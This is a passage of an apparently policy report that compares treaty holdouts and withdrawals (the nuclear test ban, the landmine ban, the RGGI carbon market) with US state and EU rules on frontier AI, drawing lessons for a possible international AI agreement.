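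In the ten-country game, a threshold of ten works because one refusal deprives every country of the benefit, including the one that refuses. The test ban puts less pressure on holdouts because nearly all countries have stopped testing anyway, so a holdout gets most of the treaty's benefit without ratifying. For thirty years the threshold has kept the treaty from taking effect without the holdouts, as its designers intended, but they still have not ratified it.

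### Why so few countries have tested since

Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. After that, India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the three had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

The test ban influences its signatories even though it is not in force. Under the law of treaties, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose unless it makes clear that it no longer intends to join. A preparatory organisation in Vienna has also built the treaty's network of instruments for detecting explosions, which the European Leadership Network's *Commentary pack 2025* (2026) calls fully operational. The network detected all six North Korean tests, so a government that considers testing must expect to be detected.

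Detected tests have not always brought heavy penalties. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests and had waived nearly all of them by the end of the year. Yet both governments, which reject the test-ban treaty, have found it useful to observe its central rule. Both announced moratoriums on testing, and India's became part of the bargain behind its 2008 exemption from nuclear export rules.

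The norm against testing may deserve less credit than the record suggests, because the leading nuclear powers had little need to test. The United States carried out more than 1,000 tests and now relies on computer simulations, so a ban preserves its lead over countries with less data. The norm is harder to maintain when a government sees an advantage in testing, which may now be the case. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing in late 2025. President Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which they deny. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, American officials have since alleged that China carried out a secret explosion in 2020, and Trump has spoken of testing "on an equal basis".

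The allegation about China shows the clearest drawback of waiting. The treaty lets members demand an inspection of a suspicious site, but only once it is in force. The monitoring network can reliably detect explosions of military significance, but a very small underground one may leave signals too faint to interpret, and only on-site inspectors could settle the argument. A lower threshold for entry into force would not have solved this dispute, since neither the United States nor China would have been bound without ratifying, but it would have let the other members inspect one another and put the network on a permanent legal footing. Money problems now threaten the network, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

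Waiting for the holdouts probably did not cause many extra nuclear tests, because India, Pakistan and North Korea would have stayed outside the treaty even if it had been in force.

### What an AI agreement could copy

An AI agreement could follow the NPT by letting countries that already have frontier models keep them and barring everyone else from building their own. The United States and China would find this easier to accept. It might suit an agreement meant to stop the spread of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. It would do little to prevent loss of control, because the developers most likely to build superintelligence first would be allowed to continue. A cut-off date would also create an AI equivalent of India, a capable latecomer with a grievance that other countries share.

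The suppliers' group is a more promising model. It began with seven countries, did not wait for a new treaty, and included a government that rejected the existing one. Few countries make advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them, so those countries could agree on export conditions in the same way. The Indian exemption suggests that such a group would come under strain because each supplier has allies and customers it would like to exempt.

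Withdrawal is harder to handle. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon almost four years after leaving the NPT, which gave other countries time to negotiate, although the negotiations failed. A country that left an AI agreement with its data centres and engineers in place might finish a forbidden training run within months. Three months' notice would be of little use unless members had already made the chips hard to convert back to training, or kept some of them under joint control.

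Violations of an AI agreement may also be harder to detect. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can release telltale gases. A large data centre is easy to find from its buildings and power supply, but from outside it looks much the same whether it is training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions. Peh and Park argue that refusing to join the NPT can itself reveal a government's intentions. Refusing to join an AI agreement would reveal less, because a government might stay out only to protect its industry. Inspectors would therefore need access to the chips or to records of their use. They would also need access to undeclared sites, because Iraq exploited inspections that covered only declared ones.

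Members of the test ban treaty built its monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to take effect. Governments could likewise start registering chips and training inspectors while they wait for a holdout. Delaying the limits themselves until the holdout joins would be far riskier. The five recognised nuclear powers had all stopped testing by the time the test ban opened for signature, so there was already a pause for the norm to protect. Frontier developers have not paused, so there would be no pause to preserve during a thirty-year wait for their governments to join.

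## The landmine ban: influence on outsiders, and members that left

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans antipersonnel mines, small explosives that go off when someone steps on them or pulls a tripwire. Members may not use, make, stockpile or trade them, and must clear those already in their soil. The convention needed ratification by any 40 countries to take effect, while the nuclear test ban, negotiated a year earlier, required ratification by 44 named countries. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out of the convention. No member left during its first 26 years, but five left between December 2025 and February 2026.

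### Why the sponsors refused exceptions

Governments first tried to restrict mines through a UN weapons convention that worked by consensus, and in May 1996 they agreed only on weak limits. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa a year later and sign a complete ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide, so no single country could block it.

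In Oslo, the United States demanded an exception for South Korea, where mines helped guard the border with the North, and a definition that left out the antipersonnel mines it packed with anti-tank mines. It also wanted members to be able to withdraw when they came under attack. Finally, it wanted either to delay the treaty until it had 60 ratifications, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and three-quarters of the countries that had made or used mines, or to let members postpone some of their duties for nine years. Under the first option, the treaty would still not be in force today.

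Canada, Norway, Austria, South Africa and the other sponsors refused, with strong support from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities. An exception for Korea would have encouraged other governments to ask for exceptions for their own dangerous borders. Most of the American mines were designed to destroy themselves after a set time, so exempting them would have left a ban that applied mainly to the cheap mines of poorer countries. The sponsors also gave up less by refusing than it seemed, because the United States had banned mine exports in 1992 and had not laid mines in large numbers since the 1991 Gulf War. The United States withdrew its proposals on 17 September, and the conference adopted the text the next day. In December 122 countries signed the treaty, which took effect on 1 March 1999.

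### How a norm spreads

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink used the mine ban as an example in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the best-known account of how norms spread. In the first stage of a norm's spread, promoters such as campaigners and sympathetic governments persuade states one at a time. The tipping point comes when about a third of all states have accepted the norm. Many others then follow quickly, often to appear respectable rather than because anyone has convinced them. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

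That third of states must include some *critical states*, whose absence would undermine the norm's purpose. A critical state that refuses to join is a holdout, but the theory doesn't require every critical state to join. About 60 countries, roughly a third of the total, supported the mine ban by May 1997. France and Britain, which had both produced mines, backed it around the middle of the year, and the number of supporters had doubled by December.

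A country that has no mines gives up little by signing, so conduct is a better test than signatures. More than fifty countries once made antipersonnel mines, and by the early 2020s only about a dozen still made them or reserved the right to. Governments almost stopped exporting them openly. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Around 2000, about a dozen governments were laying mines. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the latest annual survey by the campaign's researchers found five: Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea and Ukraine. Ukraine is the only member among them.

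Casualty figures are harder to interpret. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and unexploded munitions fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about 9 a day in 2013, then rose again. In 2025 there were 6,929, or 19 a day, 10% more than in 2024, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Just over half were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belongs to the treaty. In Myanmar, the army and its opponents are still laying mines. Many of the Syrian victims were returning home after the war to land that was still mined.

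### How much of this the treaty caused

Some of the improvement would have happened without the treaty. Long wars in Cambodia, Mozambique, Bosnia and Angola ended between 1992 and 2002, and fewer people walk into minefields once they know where the mines are. Armies had also begun to lose interest in antipersonnel mines. The Independent's *Poland ready to lay mines for 'East Shield' amid Russian threat* reports that Poland told the UN in 1995 that it had stopped making them in the mid-1980s, more than ten years before the treaty existed.

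As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, comparing members with outsiders is difficult because the countries that joined were often those with the least use for the weapon. But falling demand doesn't explain why armies destroyed mines they already owned and could have stored at little cost. The treaty gave each member four years to destroy its stockpile and ten years to clear its land, although many have needed extensions. More than half of the members with mined land reduced the contaminated area in 2024, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), the campaign's research arm.

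Finland is the best evidence that the norm could outweigh a military interest. Its army had planned to use mines against a Russian invasion, so the government stayed out of the treaty for years. It joined in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015.

The effect on holdouts is weaker and less steady. *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), by the political scientist Adam Bower, argues that the treaty changed how even non-members behaved and justified themselves. The American record supports this up to a point. President Obama promised in 2014 not to use the mines outside Korea. President Trump cancelled that policy in 2020 and President Biden restored it in 2022, but in November 2024 Biden approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. Trump again lifted the ban on their use in December 2025, and the United States has about three million in stock, according to *Understanding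 landmines*, a guide from the Quaker lobbying group FCNL. India and Pakistan laid mines along much of their border during the military standoff of 2001 and 2002. India, Israel and Myanmar sent observers to the members' meeting in December 2025, according to its *Final report* (2025), so attendance is a poor sign of restraint.

There was little leakage. Belgium giving up its mines gave Russia no more reason to make its own, and once open exports had disappeared, outsiders had few foreign customers to win. Armed groups that could no longer easily buy factory-made mines did start making their own, which MAG describes as a growing problem, but homemade mines are so cheap that many groups would probably have used them anyway.

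### Five members leave

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced in March 2025 that they intended to leave the landmine ban, and Finland followed in April, according to Amnesty International's *The ghost of a century past. Anti-personnel mines are back in Europe*. Members must give six months' notice. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

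All five border Russia, and all said they were leaving because its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had transformed their security. Russia has used antipersonnel mines heavily in that war, and its minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. Armies had been losing interest in the weapon, but it was now useful again, at least to a small country expecting a land invasion. The Baltic and Polish defence ministers said they would still protect civilians in wartime, so they didn't reject the norm's purpose. But Finland's parliament approved the exit by 157 votes to 18, which suggests that the country had not come to take the ban for granted.

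Two of the five are already planning production. Finland's armed forces want to buy a million mines from Finnish companies for about €100 million, with production starting in 2028, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). That is roughly as many as the country destroyed. Poland scrapped its stockpile while it was a member, Polskie Radio reports. According to The Independent, Poland's state-owned mine manufacturer expects orders for five to six million mines of all types, including anti-tank mines, and has raised the possibility of exports to Ukraine.

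The other members could do little about the withdrawals, because the treaty allows a country at peace to leave. *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States* (Donmez, 2025) reports that delegates expressed "regret" at their December 2025 meeting. *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) reports that at least 80,000 Europeans signed a petition against the withdrawals.

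No other member had left by late November 2026. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in, but its border is less than a sixth as long as Finland's. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, the first new members since 2017, and Lebanon acceded on 1 May 2026, bringing the total to 162. Lebanon joined even though its hostile neighbour, Israel, is a holdout. But Lebanon has many old mines to clear, and laying new ones would do little to stop Israeli air strikes. The damage may also extend to related treaties. Lithuania had already left the ban on cluster munitions in March 2025, the first country to do so.

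### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine joined the treaty in 2006 and could not leave in the same way, because if a member is at war when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal takes effect only when the war ends. In June 2025 the foreign ministry said that the treaty had put Ukraine in an unjust position by limiting its ability to defend itself (Petrenko, 2025, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*). Parliament then voted, with 299 members in favour, to suspend Ukraine's participation until Russia's aggression ends (Bereziuk, *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention on the Prohibition of Anti-Personnel*). The government told the UN that the suspension applied from 17 July.

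The treaty has no provision for suspension. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the members that formally objected to Ukraine's suspension, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. The December meeting concluded that Ukraine remained a member and could not suspend its obligations. Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, largely agrees in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He sees one possible defence, that the war is a fundamental change of circumstances, but notes that no international court has accepted that argument since the modern law of treaties took effect.

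Members therefore reacted most firmly to the country with the strongest need. They had reason to, because a ban on a weapon of war means little if any member at war can set it aside. But the rule also encourages threatened countries to leave early. If Finland had waited until Russia attacked, it would have been in Ukraine's position. Kolb wonders whether the rule will discourage other states from joining such treaties.

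Ukraine had also never finished destroying its stockpile as the treaty required, so it entered the war with a large number of mines. Finland and Poland, which had destroyed theirs, now need to buy new ones.

### A nuclear ban without nuclear powers

Campaigners tried to repeat the mine ban's success with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In July 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt it, and it took effect in January 2021 after 50 ratifications. More than seventy countries have joined, over a third of the world's total, but none has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO. No nuclear-armed state has cut its arsenal because of the treaty. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, it reached the required number without any of the critical states. The mine ban's members did have something to give up, since they included France, Britain and Italy, which was once a leading exporter of mines.

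The nuclear ban's supporters hope that voters will eventually pressure their governments. In *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog found that about 75% of Japanese respondents wanted Japan to join, against their government's position. Reading the government's arguments against the treaty, or learning that other people opposed it, lowered support but did not turn the majority against joining. The same researchers found that official arguments also reduced support in the United States. In a Dutch survey, Michal Onderco and colleagues (2021) found more support for joining if allies or nuclear-armed states joined too.

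These surveys measure whether people want to join, and don't show that the ban made anyone more hostile to nuclear weapons, since many Japanese had already opposed them for decades. Governments can apparently weaken support for such a norm by arguing against it, but they have been able to stay out even where most voters want to join.

### When a strict ban works without great powers

Much of the mine ban's benefit does not depend on the holdouts. A Mozambican farmer is safer once the mines in her field are gone, whatever Russia does. Mines had also lost much of their military value by 1997, and photographs of injured children made their harm easy to see. The sponsors were therefore right to keep the treaty strict, because American membership would have meant giving up the simple rule that made the stigma possible.

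The holdout mattered much more to Finland and Ukraine, because each faced a hostile neighbour that kept its mines, and each believed it needed mines to defend itself. A treaty that allowed retaliation in kind might have suited them better. Many countries joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons, on condition that they could retaliate in this way. The main European armies did not use gas against one another on the battlefield in the Second World War. But members can retaliate in kind only if they keep their own stockpiles, which the mine ban's sponsors wanted to eliminate.

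An AI agreement could contain rules of both kinds. A ban on using AI to identify people in any public place would protect members' own citizens whatever outsiders did, so a strict rule could begin without the leading AI powers. A limit on building the most capable models would put members closer to Finland's position if a hostile government refused it. More members would also be exposed. Russian mines mainly threaten the countries Russia might invade, so Portugal could stay in the treaty when Finland left. But a holdout could use its AI systems for cyberattacks on members anywhere, so many more of them might feel they had to leave.

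## When states opt out: a US carbon market and US state AI laws

Eleven states from Maine to Virginia limit carbon dioxide from their power plants through the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a shared permit market. The US Constitution forbids states to put tariffs on one another's goods, so members can do little to pressure a state that stays out. New Jersey and Virginia have each left and come back. Pennsylvania adopted the cap, never managed to apply it, and repealed it in 2025. There is no national law on frontier AI, but California and New York have passed their own. A developer can't escape those laws as easily as a power company can escape a state's carbon cap.

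### How a cap moves generation

Governors signed the RGGI agreement in 2005, and ten states began applying its carbon dioxide cap on 1 January 2009. The cap covers only power plants with a capacity of 25 megawatts or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*. Member states hold quarterly auctions of permits, each of which allows a plant to emit one ton of carbon dioxide.

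Electricity from members and non-members flows through the same wires. PJM, the company that runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, uses the cheapest plants first and adds more expensive ones until supply meets demand. A permit price changes that order by raising costs for fossil-fuel plants in member states. PJM's *PA RGGI 2025 Simulation Results* (2025) assumes a price of $21.35 per ton, which adds about $9 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from an efficient gas plant and about $22 to one from a typical coal plant. If a gas plant in Pennsylvania could sell at $25 and one in Ohio at $30, the permit price would raise the Pennsylvania plant's price to $34, and the Ohio plant would run first. A grid operator can make this shift in the next day's schedule, while a steelmaker needs years to move production abroad.

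*Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) found this shift in generation and transmission records. Coal plants in RGGI states generated less after the cap began, while efficient gas plants in the surrounding region generated more. *Beneficial Leakage* (Maniloff and Fell, 2015), an earlier version of the study, compared changes at these plants with changes elsewhere over the same years, controlling for coal and gas prices. Members' coal plants used 10 percentage points less of their capacity. Gas plants used 12 points more in Pennsylvania and 6 points more in Ohio. The study estimated leakage at a quarter to a third of members' apparent emissions cut.

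Total emissions still fell, because the plants that made up the lost generation were cleaner. Suppose a coal plant in Maryland generates 100 megawatt-hours less and emits 100 tons less, and a gas plant in Ohio makes up the difference and emits 41 tons more. Leakage is 41%, but total emissions fall by 59 tons. Maniloff and Fell estimated that the move to cleaner plants outside the region cut combined emissions by an additional 3% to 5%.

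These estimates are uncertain because cheap shale gas reached Pennsylvania and Ohio in the same years as the cap. Any plant on the connected eastern grid may also have responded to RGGI, so it can't reliably show what would have happened without the program. Roach and Gittings (2025), in *Power sector emissions under tightening carbon dioxide quotas*, chose their comparison states with this in mind and concluded that earlier findings of leakage may be biased. They found that emissions from members' coal plants fell, with mixed results for gas, and that the effects grew after members tightened the cap in 2014. Before then, the cap was well above actual emissions and gave plants little reason to change.

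### What if Pennsylvania had joined?

Pennsylvania exports more electricity than almost any other state, so its membership would have mattered far more than that of a state like Vermont. PJM simulated the 2025 power market with and without Pennsylvania in RGGI. The table shows the changes membership would have caused. It groups New Jersey, Maryland and Delaware because they were already members.

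| | Electricity generated (million MWh) | Carbon dioxide (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | −67.3 | −50.0 |
| New Jersey, Maryland and Delaware | +18.6 | +8.2 |
| West Virginia | +13.4 | +14.9 |
| Ohio | +12.6 | +9.6 |
| Virginia | +11.5 | +5.9 |
| Rest of PJM | +11.8 | +9.2 |
| Whole grid | +0.6 | −2.1 |

Pennsylvania's emissions would fall by 52%, but increases elsewhere would offset about 96% of the cut. If only increases in non-member states count as leakage, leakage would still be 79%. West Virginia accounts for the largest share because its extra power would come mostly from coal, whereas Fell and Maniloff found a switch to gas.

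The simulation covers a single year and doesn't let the charge affect which plants companies build. It also fixes the permit price, whereas under a real cap the price would rise if members' plants needed more permits than were available. But two other forecasts are similar. Pennsylvania State University's energy policy centre, CELP (2021), estimated that increases elsewhere would offset 86% of the state's cut, and Charles River Associates' *Implications of Pennsylvania’s participation in RGGI on regional emissions and prices* (2025) also found that they would offset nearly all of it. *RGGI Emissions and Health Implications of PA Entry into RGGI* (2022) instead forecasts that the state's emissions would fall 40% between 2022 and 2030, with only a slight offset from other states, and that cleaner air would bring at least $17.7 billion in health benefits.

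Leakage on this scale gives a hesitant state a good argument for staying out. Each state that stays out leaves more uncapped plants that could replace output from the next state's plants if that state joined.

### Three states that left

New Jersey was a founding member of RGGI. In 2011 its Republican governor, Chris Christie, announced that it would leave, calling the programme a tax on electricity that did nothing for the environment. By 1 January 2012 RGGI was down to nine states, according to *The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative* (Ramseur 2013). Christie's Democratic successor, Phil Murphy, brought the state back in 2020.

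Virginia joined the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative in 2021 under a Democratic governor. His Republican successor, Glenn Youngkin, objected to the effect on electricity bills, and the state's air pollution board voted in June 2023 to leave at the end of that year. A court ruled the exit unlawful in 2024, but Virginia stayed out while the state appealed. Democrats won the elections for governor and attorney general in 2025, and the new attorney general dropped the appeal in March 2026 (Graham 2026, *Virginia formally back in Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*). Virginia resumed participation on 1 July 2026.

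In its first three years as a member, Virginia received nearly $830 million from the programme for flood protection and for energy efficiency in poorer households. But customers pay for the permits. In September, *Tracking Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative* (Locke, 2026) reported that customers of Dominion Energy, the state's main electricity company, faced a new charge on their bills.

In Pennsylvania, Governor Tom Wolf, a Democrat, began the process of joining RGGI in 2019 without the Republican legislature's approval. Pennsylvania's membership formally started on 1 July 2022, but a court blocked it a week later, and the state withdrew its permits from the September auction, according to RGGI. In November 2023 the court ruled that the charge was a tax, which only the legislature could impose. Governor Josh Shapiro, also a Democrat, appealed, but on 12 November 2025 he signed a repeal to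 end a four-month budget dispute with Republicans. Aton (2025), in *RGGI exit ends Pennsylvania’s only major climate policy*, notes that no governor of either party had signed a law quitting RGGI before.

Leakage featured more in the Pennsylvania debate than in the other two. Opponents said companies would build new gas plants in other states, according to WHYY's *Breaking the Pa. budget impasse hinged on ditching a major climate initiative*. The Republican leader of the state Senate had requested PJM's simulation. The Commonwealth Foundation, a think tank that opposed membership, calculates that developers proposed 38% less new generating capacity in Pennsylvania in 2019–2024 than in the previous six years, while Ohio's project pipeline grew by 33%. Some developers may have avoided Pennsylvania because they expected a cap, but a slowdown was likely anyway because the state had just had a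 boom in gas plant construction.

The norm that a state should charge its power plants for carbon has survived in the north-east but has not spread far. Rising electricity prices had frightened lawmakers in non-member states, and expansion had stalled by late 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Northeastern Climate Pact’s Growth Stalls as Pennsylvania Exits* (2025). The regional market has not led to a national one either. The House of Representatives passed a national cap in 2009, but the Senate never passed a bill.

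Members have found it easier to make leaving difficult than to penalize states that stay out. Governor Youngkin took Virginia out of the carbon market by regulation. ICAP (2026), an international partnership of governments with carbon markets, reports that the Virginia legislature passed bills stating explicitly that the law requires membership, so that a future governor could not easily do the same. A future legislature could still repeal that law.

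### Charging for imported power

RGGI's members knew about leakage before their market opened, and RGGI (2007), a report by staff from the member states, examined how to monitor and limit it. One remedy is to require permits for the emissions from imported power. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) proposed this when Pennsylvania was preparing to join, but RGGI has never adopted it. States may not discriminate against commerce from other states, and a federal agency regulates wholesale electricity, so the requirement would probably have led to a lawsuit.

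California's carbon market has charged for emissions from imported power since 2013. Importers can reduce the charge by sending their cleanest power, much as steelmakers can reduce the EU's charge by sending their cleanest steel. A company in Oregon with a hydroelectric dam and a coal plant can sell the dam's power to California and the coal power at home, without changing what either plant generates.

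Lo Prete, Tyagi and Hohl (2018) compared western power plants before and after the charge, using monthly data from 2009 to 2016. They estimated that California's policy cut output from its efficient gas plants by 14% and raised coal generation across the West by about 4%, a leakage rate of about 70%. *Integrating electricity markets* (2018) is more positive, finding that more trade between western states still lowered carbon dioxide emissions on balance. It infers that California had limited the carbon in its imports fairly well. The studies measure different things, so both could be right, but neither suggests that a charge on imports ends leakage.

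### What the AI laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments.

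Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers replace much of the text with rules modelled on California's. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee these developers. Penalties rise to $3 million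 for repeat violations.

Neither law depends on where a developer has its headquarters. New York's covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it can apply to a Texas company whose chatbot New Yorkers use. SB 53 defines a developer by what it has trained and has no location requirement. It is less certain whether SB 53 can be applied to a company that does no business in California, and the state would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign developer that publishes its model's files for free and has no office or bank account there.

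### Have developers moved?

No leading developer is known to have moved its headquarters or withheld a model from Californians because of SB 53. New York's law is too new to tell whether it will have either effect.

Companies have talked about leaving. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and made them liable for some disasters. OpenAI argued that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so that prediction was never tested. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California over the state's scrutiny of the company's conversion to a for-profit structure, rather than AI regulation. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. Elon Musk moved the headquarters of SpaceX and the social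 network X to Texas after citing a California law about schools and pupils' gender identity.

Companies have withheld other products from individual states. In 2018 Google launched a feature that matched users' selfies to faces in paintings, but left out Illinois and Texas. Sony has refused to sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognises faces, in Illinois. Both states restrict the collection of biometric data, and Illinois lets individuals sue. These products were minor for their makers and the possible damages were large, whereas SB 53 imposes light duties and California is a huge market.

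Restructuring would not help much either. A developer can't get under the revenue threshold by moving its model into a small subsidiary, because the law also counts affiliated companies' revenue. It can't divide training into stages to stay below 10²⁶ calculations, because later fine-tuning counts towards the total. It could train a slightly smaller model, but would then fall behind competitors that do the paperwork.

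AI companies have not moved away en masse from states with AI laws, but this is weak evidence that they would stay under stricter ones. Newsom vetoed the bill that companies said would drive them out, and Hochul removed the ban on risky releases from New York's bill. Both governors dropped the burdens most likely to make companies move, as European governments did when they gave steelmakers free permits.

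### Selling and computing

The design of a state AI law affects how easily developers can avoid it, and a law that applies to models sold in the state can be expensive to avoid. A hypothetical developer earns $10 billion a year in the United States, 12% of it in California, roughly the state's share of the population. To escape such a law in California, it would have to give up $1.2 billion a year. Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents might cost it a few million dollars, so it stays and complies.

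The same developer wants to build a data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year, or 876 million kilowatt-hours. A state tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would cost it nearly $9 million a year. It can avoid the tax without losing customers by building in the next state. Some data centres must be close to their users or to other networks, but developers can train models almost anywhere with enough power.

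Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that taxes on electricity or water may lead AI companies to move computing to cheaper jurisdictions, including other countries. They report that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Northern Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, and existing ones are unlikely to leave over a modest tax, so new construction will be a better measure of its effect. Relocation would not defeat a tax meant only to pay for local power lines, since the demand would leave too, but it would defeat a tax meant to limit dangerous training, because the training could continue elsewhere.

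Rules on sales also have a firmer legal basis than one might expect. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a Californian law that bars the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small pens, even though nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. California could do this because it held its own farmers to the same rule. The European Union similarly relies on access to its market. But a rule on sales has less force against a company that doesn't need to sell. If a developer trained a model in Texas and used it only for its own research, New York would struggle to claim that the model was in the state.

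### The federal response

Members of Congress tried to block state AI laws before either of these became law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate first softened the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach a ban to the annual defence bill.

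On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws he considered burdensome. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with those laws. The order singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. An executive order can't cancel a state law, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

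In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to deal with catastrophic risks and disclose them. In exchange, states could not pass or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft also required audits of leading developers twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By early December 2026 Congress had not overridden either state's law.

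SB 53 and the RAISE Act probably did not provoke the campaign for a federal ban. The House voted for its moratorium four months before Newsom signed SB 53, and it was responding to hundreds of state bills on subjects from deepfakes to hiring. The RAISE Act did draw a direct reaction when one of its sponsors, Alex Bores, ran for Congress. A political fund backed by technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made him its first target.

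There is better evidence that the state laws have shaped what a national rule might contain. New York copied much of California's text, so developers face similar duties in two large markets. SB 53 also allows California to accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, which would make it easier to hand oversight to the federal government. The June draft would have frozen the states' power over model development, but it paired the freeze with federal duties on the same catastrophic risks. In May 2025 the House had offered the states nothing in exchange for a freeze.

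If more states wrote different rules, developers might press for a national law so that they had only one set of rules to follow. Power companies under RGGI had less reason to do so, because they could move generation across the grid. But a weak national law would give developers a single set of rules just as well as a strong one. A federal law that overrode state laws would improve safety only if it kept at least California's duties and left states free to regulate what it did not cover.

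## AI rules and declarations that leading countries or companies declined

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers an AI model in the EU, even if its home government opposes the law. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025 but must still obey the Act. The declarations that governments signed in late 2026 apply only to the signatories and require little of them. Meta stayed out of one of these, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in November 2026 and therefore has no duties under that declaration.

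### How the AI Act reaches foreign developers

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Like California's rule on pork, it applies based on where a product is sold. A developer in Seoul that has no European office but sells a model to Polish hospitals has the same duties as a French developer, and must also appoint a representative in the EU. According to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the law also covers foreign suppliers of AI systems if organisations in the EU use the output.

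Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

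The law is much harder to apply to a developer that sells nothing in Europe. It exempts AI built only for military or national security purposes, as well as most research done before a product reaches the market. An explanatory passage also suggests that a model is not on the market while its developer uses it only for internal work that affects nobody's rights. A company that kept its most dangerous model for its own researchers might therefore have very few obligations to the EU, even though an accident with that model could harm Europeans.

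### A voluntary code under a binding law

The AI Act describes developers' duties in general terms, so 13 independent experts drew up a more detailed code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) explains that the code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies to those with the most advanced ones. Companies that sign the code and follow it have an accepted way of showing that they obey the law, while those that don't sign have to show this by other means and give up some legal certainty.

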